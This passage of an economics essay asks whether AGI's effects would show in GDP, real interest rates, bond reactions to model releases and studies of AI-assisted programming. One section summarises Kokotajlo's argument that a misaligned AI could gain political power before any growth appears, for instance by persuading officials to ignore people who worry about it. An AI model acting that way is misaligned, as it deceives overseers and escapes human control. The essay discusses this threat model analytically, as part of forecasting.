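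The error could be larger in public services. Government agencies rarely sell what they produce, so statisticians value much of their output at what it costs to provide. If a tax office used AI to process the same number of returns with half the staff, its measured output would fall. Hospitals and schools are also hard to measure, because counting appointments and pupils is easier than judging how much healthier or better educated people become. In a sector that makes up a tenth of the economy, an unrecorded improvement of 10% a year would hide one percentage point of growth. Statisticians could miss that for some time, but they would probably notice longer lives or much shorter waiting lists.

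### The productivity J-curve

The national accounts count a firm's software purchase as investment, but when the firm pays staff to learn the software, redesign their jobs around it and clean up old records, the accounts mostly count only the cost. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a new general-purpose technology requires a lot of this unrecorded investment, so measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve because the measured gain dips and then climbs on a graph.

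Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year, and for three years its workers spend 3% of their time reorganising for AI. Sales fall to $97, but the workers also create $3 worth of new skills and routines each year, so true output is still $100. The statistics miss the $3, so measured productivity falls by 3% in the first year. In the fourth year, everyone returns to ordinary work and the new routines raise sales to $102. Measured productivity rises by 5.2%, although true output rises by only 2%. Part of that 2% is a return on the $9 of unrecorded investment.

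Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising, because a steady amount lowers measured output by the same sum every year. To conceal one percentage point of extra growth a year, it must rise by 1% of GDP every year. To conceal five points a year for three years, it would have to reach 15% of GDP. If all of it were staff time, the average full-time employee would spend about six hours of a 40-hour week on reorganising and retraining. Managers would certainly notice that, even if it did not appear in the national accounts. The J-curve can explain a few years of disappointing growth during a moderate improvement, but it would be unlikely to hide a very large one.

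Brynjolfsson believes that AI has begun raising measured productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports the evidence he gave in the Financial Times in early 2026. Revised figures showed about 403,000 fewer new jobs, while GDP grew at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter, so fewer workers seemed to be producing more. The Decoder noted that data center spending could explain the growth, and that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm. Later official figures put growth in that quarter far below 3.7%, which removes much of the support for his claim.

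### A new product in a chain index

Even with perfect records of every purchase, statisticians must combine thousands of products into one number. They used to value each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gave this up because computer prices had fallen so far that growth estimates depended heavily on which base year it chose, according to a 1995 article quoted in a comment on John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. The bureau now compares each year with the next, using the prices of both, and multiplies the results together.

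This example shows how such an index accounts for a valuable new product. A household spends $1,000 a month. In the second year, an AI doctor goes on sale for $10 a consultation, and the household buys one consultation a month. The household would rather lose $300 a month than do without the AI doctor.

| Each month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods, at $1 each | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
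| AI consultations | none | 1 at $10 | 2 at $5 |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Measured growth over the year | | 0% | 0.75% |
| Surplus from the AI doctor | none | $290 | at least $290 |

The AI doctor had no price in the first year, so statisticians can compare only the prices of ordinary goods, which have not changed. Spending has not changed either, so measured growth in the second year is zero. Yet the household is $290 a month better off, as if its pay had risen 29%.

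In the third year a consultation costs half as much and the household buys twice as many. At the old prices, the value of its purchases rises from $1,000 to $1,010, or 1%. At the new prices, it rises from $995 to $1,000, or 0.5%. The index takes the geometric mean of the two, about 0.75%. If the price kept halving and use kept doubling for five years, measured output would rise by less than 4% in total.

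### Why better surveys would not fix GDP

A perfect GDP-B survey would repair the figure for the second year, because it would find the missing $290. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts this but thinks that GDP has a deeper fault. Phil Trammell, an economist who also helped build the Transformation Tracker, starts from how growth is defined:

growth = (share of spending on good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share on good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

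He imagines an economy that produces only food, 5% more of it each year, so GDP also grows by 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once the supply of quartets is large enough to matter, it grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music. Because they already have plenty to eat, they value quartets more and more relative to food. When quartets account for half of spending, growth is 3%. As their share approaches 100%, growth approaches 1%. Everyone is better off than they would have been without quartets, but GDP is lower.

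If the quartets later disappeared, people would have exactly what they would have had if nobody had invented them, but measured GDP would be lower. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell compares two histories of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Statisticians who measured everything perfectly could still find different growth rates for the two histories. The rates are sure to match only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. But a hungry person spends a much larger share of their income on food.

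Trammell concludes that "real GDP is not a quantity". Anson Ho, who interviewed him, replied that some quantities in physics also depend on the route taken, such as the work done in moving an object. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine Trammell's main point that real GDP is an index of changes along one route and doesn't measure the size of a pile of goods.

In the growth models discussed earlier, growth slows because there are still things machines can't do, but Trammell's mechanism can slow measured growth even when machines do everything. Anyone can already get unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If AI kept inventing desirable products that were hard to make at first, old products would become almost free and spending could keep moving to the scarce new ones. Measured growth might then hardly change.

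This could happen, but Trammell doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. He thinks it would be "pretty weird" if measured growth stayed near today's rate indefinitely. His median guess is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, which would be obvious. But he finds it plausible that growth could look unimpressive for a while even as the world becomes remarkably different.

New products can pull down measured growth only if people spend a lot on them, and GDP statistics record that spending, so we can check whether this is already happening. Collis puts American revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion in 2024, or about 0.024% of GDP. Even a hundred times that revenue would be only 2.4%. AI may eventually invent products that take up half of a household's budget, but households would very likely know they were buying them.

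### Decisive events before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP may respond to AI only after what he calls the point of no return. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He rejects, for example, the inference that transformative AI must be more than five years away because it would otherwise already be raising world output.

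He argues that advances in AI would lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different advances and after different delays. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, and it requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A misaligned AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring people who worried about it. Governments in a cold war could also keep their best AI off the market.

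In one of his scenarios, a government pools the country's computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $88 million, so hardly any firm would use it in place of an employee. The statistics would correctly show no economic effect, even though the system was already influencing the government. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added that growth might slow at first. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a major new technology can reduce output and employment while firms pay to adapt to it.

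Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not grow much faster until about 1850. He argues that if AI's effects resemble a much faster industrial revolution, AI's equivalent of the conquests could also come before the growth.

Kokotajlo later reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed and still expected growth to speed up before any point of no return. AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could profit from one generation in the months or years before a much better one arrived. This is a strong reply for systems that are sold openly, but it doesn't apply to a system that a government or laboratory keeps to itself.

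A commenter on another copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, disputed its history, arguing that someone with good records might have noticed a change before 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already fast by ancient standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth also doubled after 1500, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo pointed out that world output had grown just as fast in some earlier centuries, but he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that the most advanced countries were a better place to look than the world as a whole.

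Kokotajlo defines a noticeable acceleration as growth of about 9% a year or more. National statistics could show an unusual boom well before growth reached that rate. His argument is a reason not to treat normal growth as evidence that AI is under control. It doesn't challenge the third premise, because it doesn't depend on any error in the figures.

### How much could stay hidden

Even a generous estimate of the growth that the statistics miss is about two percentage points a year. That includes 0.3 points for the surplus from chatbots, 0.6 for quality improvements as large as those in smartphones, and 1 for reorganisation that firms don't record as investment. The estimate also assumes that the statistics had none of these problems before AI, when they already had some.

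If the statistics missed two percentage points of growth a year, they could miss everything Cowen expects and most of the gain in Anthropic's middle scenario, in which AI raises GDP by about 8% by 2030. Growth of 10% or 15% would still be visible. The premise that the records would capture large effects therefore holds if AI has transformed the economy, except possibly for Trammell's new products, but it fails for moderate gains, which could remain partly hidden for years.

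Figures that don't depend on price indexes avoid some of these problems. The labor share, for example, is the dollars paid to workers divided by the dollars firms earn, so calculating it doesn't require estimating how much better a chatbot has become. Physical quantities don't depend on price indexes either, and Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how fast people are using up resources.

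Electricity limits how many AI workers there can be. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts at full load, so Cunningham's 100 million AI workers, at one chip each, would need 70 gigawatts before cooling. That is about a seventh of the average output of American power stations, though newer chips need less power for the same work. Utilities would notice AI on that scale. But chips use about the same power whether they run an AGI-level system or a mediocre chatbot, so if a company replaced the chatbot with the AGI-level system on existing machines, its electricity use would not change at first. The slight rise that the Transformation Tracker found in the growth of electricity generation is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about what the AI can do.

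Construction and trade data would show more about what AI was doing for everyone else. An economy that made twice as many physical goods would need more factories, warehouses, steel and cement, and ships and trucks would carry more tonnes of freight. Officials can count these things without judging their quality. But the counts would rise late, because buildings take years to plan and finish. Tariffs can also change trade volumes for reasons unrelated to AI. And an AGI that did only cognitive work might produce mostly software, advice and entertainment, which don't add to freight tonnage.

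No single physical quantity is enough to show how much the economy has grown. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, the output of juice would rise enormously without making the economy much bigger in any useful sense. Electricity, construction and freight would be more convincing if they all rose together. If all three stayed near their old trends for several years, AI might still have given people far better medicine and advice, but it could hardly have doubled the amount of physical goods they had.

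## What interest rates and share prices imply

Output and freight figures measure past activity, but bond and share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could move years before AI raised output.

The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, may be the most useful price to watch. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real rates should rise before transformative AI arrives, whether people expect it to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who expects to be several times richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone also has little reason to save. If many people hold either expectation, lenders become scarce and real rates rise.

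### The formula and an example

In the simplest case, with no uncertainty, the real rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount consumption just because it comes later. A yearly risk of extinction adds to it.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. When σ is low, people badly want smooth consumption, so growth raises the interest rate more.

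Economists usually set σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2. Chow and colleagues use 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Suppose investors see an 80% chance that growth will be 2% a year for the next decade and a 20% chance that it will be 10%. At 2% growth, people consume 1.22 times as much after ten years, so an extra dollar is then worth 1/1.22, or 0.82, of what it is worth to them now. At 10% growth, they consume 2.59 times as much, and the extra dollar is worth only 0.39. The average is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.73. If people also discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, a promise of one dollar in ten years is worth 66 cents today, compared with 74 cents if growth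 were sure to be 2%. The chance of faster growth therefore raises the yield on the promise from 3.0% to 4.2%.

Expected growth rises by 1.6 points. The interest rate rises less because an extra dollar matters most in the outcome where people stay poorer. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Chance investors give it | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Extinction within ten years |
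|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.3 points | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 20% | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +6.5 | +7.4 |

Real rates can therefore show whether investors consider explosive growth likely, but a 5% chance would be hard to detect. Rates would also rise less if the fast growth came later. If it began only after five years, the 20% chance of 10% growth would raise the ten-year rate by about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.2.

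### Do real rates track growth?

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked government bonds with later GDP growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, GDP tended to grow faster over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They also used surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher over the next decade, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample of ordinary bonds, with expected inflation subtracted, the difference was only 0.19 points.

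They trust changes over time more than levels. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data, and by 0.53 on average, about half of what logarithmic utility implies. Using that average reduces the 1.2 points in the example to about 0.7.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Expected growth accounts for 1% to 27% of the variation in real rates, so most of it has other causes, such as ageing populations. The comparisons with later growth also contain less information than the number of data points suggests, because the American series runs from 1999 to 2022, barely two separate decades. A test based on news about patents, which might have separated cause from coincidence, was unfinished in the 2023 version.

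None of the four countries grew by 10% a year for a decade, so applying the results to AGI means extrapolating a long way. Chow and colleagues reply that such an enormous change in growth should outweigh everything else that affects interest rates. That is reasonable for 30% growth, but Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that 5% growth would be hard to infer from interest rates.

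The theory has exceptions even for very fast growth. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that enriches everybody gives nobody a reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and the kind of growth does matter here, because new products can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. If AI kept inventing things as desirable as Trammell's string quartets, people might keep saving to buy them later.

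### Real yields in late 2026

The US government sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with consumer prices. On 23 November 2026, five-year TIPS yielded 2.58% above inflation, ten-year TIPS 2.78% and thirty-year TIPS 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German financial site Aktiencheck. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

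If people discount the future by 1% a year and have logarithmic utility, a real yield of 2.78% implies expected growth of about 1.8% per person a year, which is quite ordinary. But the formula explains the level of rates badly. Real rates were deeply negative during the pandemic recession, which, taken literally, would mean investors expected to grow poorer for years. The rise in yields over the past year is more interesting than their level. The Transformation Tracker's "mild evidence" rating in July covered only part of that rise.

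Expected Federal Reserve rate increases are the obvious rival explanation. Consumer prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to October, and investors were almost certain of an interest rate increase in December. When the ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days in November, Aktiencheck attributed the jump to expectations of a stricter Fed in another article titled *US-Anleihen* (2026). Investors expected about four increases by September 2027. Even if those added a full percentage point to short-term rates for two years, they would raise the ten-year average of those rates by only 0.2 points. The Fed can explain the whole rise only if investors expect high rates to last much longer than two years.

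Inflation risk is a weaker explanation, because TIPS protect their owners against it. The inflation rate implied by the gap between ordinary bonds and TIPS stayed between 2.20% and 2.24% during the November jump. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary bonds, so in a turbulent week their yields can overstate the real interest rate.

Government deficits may matter more. Official projections show federal debt rising from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055, and the Treasury may have to offer higher yields to find buyers. Companies that build data centers compete for the same savings. Halperin mentioned a bond of about $27 billion from Meta and thought such borrowing was probably already pushing rates up. Such a rise would be an effect of AI, but it requires only that lenders expect Meta to repay them.

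All these influences could be at work together, and a yield does not show how much each contributes. A high real yield also does not guarantee fast growth. The ten-year real yield reached its record high of 4.41%, 1.6 percentage points above the yield of November 2026, in January 2000, near the height of the dot-com boom. American growth over the next ten years averaged only about 2% a year.

### Bond yields when new models come out

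A more direct test is to track bond yields around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, partly because outsiders often see a model early. For comparison, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year.

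Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and TIPS yields fell too. If investors had taken each release as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen. In a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. In the longer window the figure is 13%, which is weak evidence.

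Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, when the news about AI progress was good, which sharpens the conflict with Chow and colleagues' prediction.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi suggested that the releases had made investors more pessimistic about growth, or less inclined to believe in either "doom" (human extinction) or "bliss" (the end of scarcity). Bond prices don't show which of these two outcomes investors expect, because both reduce the value of future payments to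 them.

In the 2026 version, the same kind of model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.5 points, most of the growth that people normally expect. Andrews and Farboodi find the size surprising and discuss three ways in which good news could lower yields:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the savers who hold safe bonds expect lower wages. Those savers then save more.
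- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

The economist Hanno Lustig defends the last of these in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Kung and Paron. When productivity slows, the government loses a lot of tax revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of revenue lost. When productivity speeds up, most of the gain goes toward paying its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year could lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. A tiny improvement in expected growth would then be enough to explain the falls in yields around model releases. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default mostly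 did not change around the releases, though it should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

There are also reasons to doubt that the releases caused the falls. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and nearly every trading day that year was within three weeks of one. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate overlapping releases, but it assumes that yields respond to each release in much the same way. The implied total fall also doesn't match the change in yields. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points, but the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 1.8% in November 2025. Either other forces pushed yields up by about three points over the same period, or many of the falls were smaller or did not last.

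The result also depends on which releases one counts. Daniel Björkegren extended the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

If the falls in yields are real, low yields are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI. But yields could still rise if investors came to expect growth of 30%. A small improvement in the outlook could lower yields by making government debt safer, while an enormous one could raise them by giving people less reason to save.

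### What share prices add

High valuations of AI and chip companies show that investors expect large profits, which need not come from explosive growth. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year and expect a company's profits to grow by 3% a year forever. They will pay 1/(0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times, next year's profit. A company worth $3 trillion therefore needs to earn $150 billion, about half a percent of American GDP. Some of that could come from competitors. If employers replaced staff with AI and 1% of GDP moved from wages to the profits of AI companies, those profits would be worth about $6 trillion at the same multiple, even if GDP did not grow.

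Faster growth could even lower share prices in general. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. With impatience of 1% and σ of 0.5, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5%, and a share in the whole economy's profits sells for 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or 33 times earnings. Growth of 5% gives a real rate of 11%, and the multiple falls to 17. When σ is 1 the two effects cancel out, and when it is higher, prices rise. (One sentence in Chow and colleagues' paper states this the wrong way round, though their numerical example agrees with the formula.)

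Chow and colleagues give other reasons for caution about share prices. Extinction would make all shares worthless, so fear of it lowers share prices but raises interest rates. A government might seize a company that built AGI, or the company might have promised to give away its profits. They also pointed out in 2023 that the company might not be listed on a stock exchange, which matters less now that investors can buy Anthropic's shares.

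Companies' investment may be more informative than their share prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. In the paper's model, spending on this scale implies that the firms expect a productivity boom, though a very uncertain one. Some of the spending could instead be defensive, if each firm fears losing existing customers to a rival with better AI.

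Andrews and Farboodi found no clear or consistent response to model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use. This makes the bond result harder to interpret, because if the releases changed what investors believed about AI, one would expect Nvidia's share price to be among the first to react.

### Are investors in a position to know?

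In the first version of their argument, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low long-term real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. People who expect AGI soon usually choose the second explanation, because few bond traders follow AI research closely.

An episode from February 2026 can support either side. Citrini, a research firm, published a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI had wiped out most white-collar incomes. The memo spread widely and the stock market fell, allegedly in response. Halperin sees this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if a fictional memo really moved prices, many investors had not yet thought through a scenario that AI researchers had discussed for years.

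Investors can bet on distant growth without waiting for it. If the real yield on a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at the end rose from 3.2% to 5.2%, its price would fall by 44%. Anyone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could buy them back at the lower price. The bet pays off as soon as other investors come to expect the growth too, which could be long before AGI affects output. Until then, the short sellers lose about 3.2% a year after inflation, and if yields fall first, lenders may demand more collateral than the short sellers have. A few well-informed investors are also unlikely to move yields far on their own in a government debt market worth about $32 trillion.

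The objection about who gets the wealth looks harder to answer. In the formula, g is the consumption growth that savers expect for themselves. If the economy is about to grow by 5% a year but the people who hold bonds expect only 1%, the real rate could be 2% instead of 6%. But extreme inequality might also raise rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households will control AI workers in proportion to their wealth when the AI is invented. In his main scenarios, competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%. In a later paper of his, AI lowers rates. The newsletter Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

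Ordinary real yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth with widely shared gains is likely in the next decade. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors expect an AI boom that makes a small group rich.

### Expected AI and AI already at work

Interest rates reflect investors' beliefs about the future, so they can show deployed AI only to the extent that investors know about it. If investors do know, rates should move long before output does. In the earlier example, a system raises output by 30% as it spreads over ten years. It adds very little to growth at first, but an average of 2.6 percentage points a year over the decade. If investors were sure of this and everyone shared in the gains, the ten-year real rate would rise by about 2.7 points as soon as investors found out.

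If investors saw a 20% chance of a deployed system with gradual effects, the rate would rise by about half a point. It rose by one point over the past year, which is what the formula gives for a 40% chance if nothing else changed. But much else did change, including inflation and the outlook for the Fed, so the rise does not show that investors see a 40% chance. It is still large enough that bond rates are weaker evidence against such a system than against a widespread belief in imminent 30% growth.

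Bond and share prices would provide even less evidence of a system that its developer kept secret. Employees who knew about it might trade on that knowledge, but they would have to sell an enormous quantity of bonds to change the yield noticeably.

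## Studies of workers, firms and AI company sales

A firm using an AGI-level system should get more done. Software is the best industry in which to check this, because programmers adopted AI early, keep dated records of almost every change they make, and can release new programs without first building a factory.

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was. People reported starting a lot of projects with Claude Code, but Patel saw no wave of features that would not otherwise exist. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and he said this had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Patel was unimpressed, because compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, could be said to write all of a program's code.

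Amodei agreed that lines of code are a weak measure and listed more demanding milestones. One is AI doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, followed by AI doing all of it. The last is a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. An AGI-level system in general use would have reached all of these except perhaps the last, since engineers might find new work directing the AI.

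### Timing programmers with and without AI

Patel also cited a trial by METR that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, picked 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could do with AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers themselves thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. (Patel remembered the result as a fall in how much code they merged, but METR had measured the time each task took.)

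Those figures are for the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the trial.

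Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of their AI-free tasks. Some ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

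METR therefore calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued it, but the first group also valued it while it was slowing them down. Still, the trial is decent evidence against AGI-level coding tools in late 2025. A developer with such a tool would only need to describe the task and check the result, so even the tasks that people were willing to risk doing without AI should have taken less than half as long with it.

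### Time saved and value gained

Workers' estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. With one wording, the median estimate was 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

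These numbers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

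Even accurate answers about speed would overstate the gain in value. METR (2026) explains why with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, she produces four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and she still spends half her day on each activity, she produces four documents and eight code changes.

- Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
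- Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies somewhere between. If the value of her work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The three figures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67%, 200% and 124%. If asked how long today's work would have taken without AI, she would truthfully answer "three times as long", although her work is worth only 124% more. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project could easily do without it.

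METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates implied time savings by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR calls this a soft upper bound and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

If AI made every part of the engineer's job five times as fast, she would do both the tasks that filled her day before AI and the tasks that fill it now five times as fast, and the value of her output would also rise fivefold. An AGI-level system should come close to that, at least in jobs done entirely at a computer. If respondents who report three times the speed but at most twice the value are roughly right about both, AI is helping with only some of their work.

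### A company that doubled its merged code

Company records avoid some of the errors that come from relying on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it is merged into the company's code.

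The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase may not have been due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and subtracted the change among developers whose use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. On the researchers' preferred estimate, AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026.

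The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically conclusive. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly count some of AI's effect as part of a general trend in early 2026.

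The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise their counts, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer roughly doubled, but bug fixes rose even faster, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. They also could not measure the value of the added code.

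The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise afterwards, at least for a while, though such a crude measure would miss many defects. This suggests that the company had been doing some of its human review out of habit and could drop it, in which case review may slow AI down less in future than it has so far.

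AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. An AGI-level system should not have had so much trouble with old code, since a skilled engineer can learn an old system in a few months. The company also paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so a lack of money does not explain why output only doubled. The researchers consider the company an unusually favorable case, and companies less eager to use AI probably gained less.

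### From code to finished software

Merged code is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each later stage. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

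The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the programmer watches. An autonomous agent works alone and submits a finished pull request. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
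|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

So a developer who used all three would save 180% more sets of changes, but issue only about 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a bottleneck like the one in growth theory. Each stage needs the output of the one before and some human effort to decide what belongs together, check it and prepare it for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

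Their fitted model makes it possible to ask what unlimited code would do. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage grows by

(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If G is infinite for lines of code, files grow by a factor of 1.59. Putting 1.59 back into the formula gives 1.32 for commits, and repeating the step gives 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases. Unlimited code would therefore raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the amount of code, had already raised releases by about that much. Agents have raised them more because they also help with the later stages, and the autonomous ones can prepare an entire pull request.

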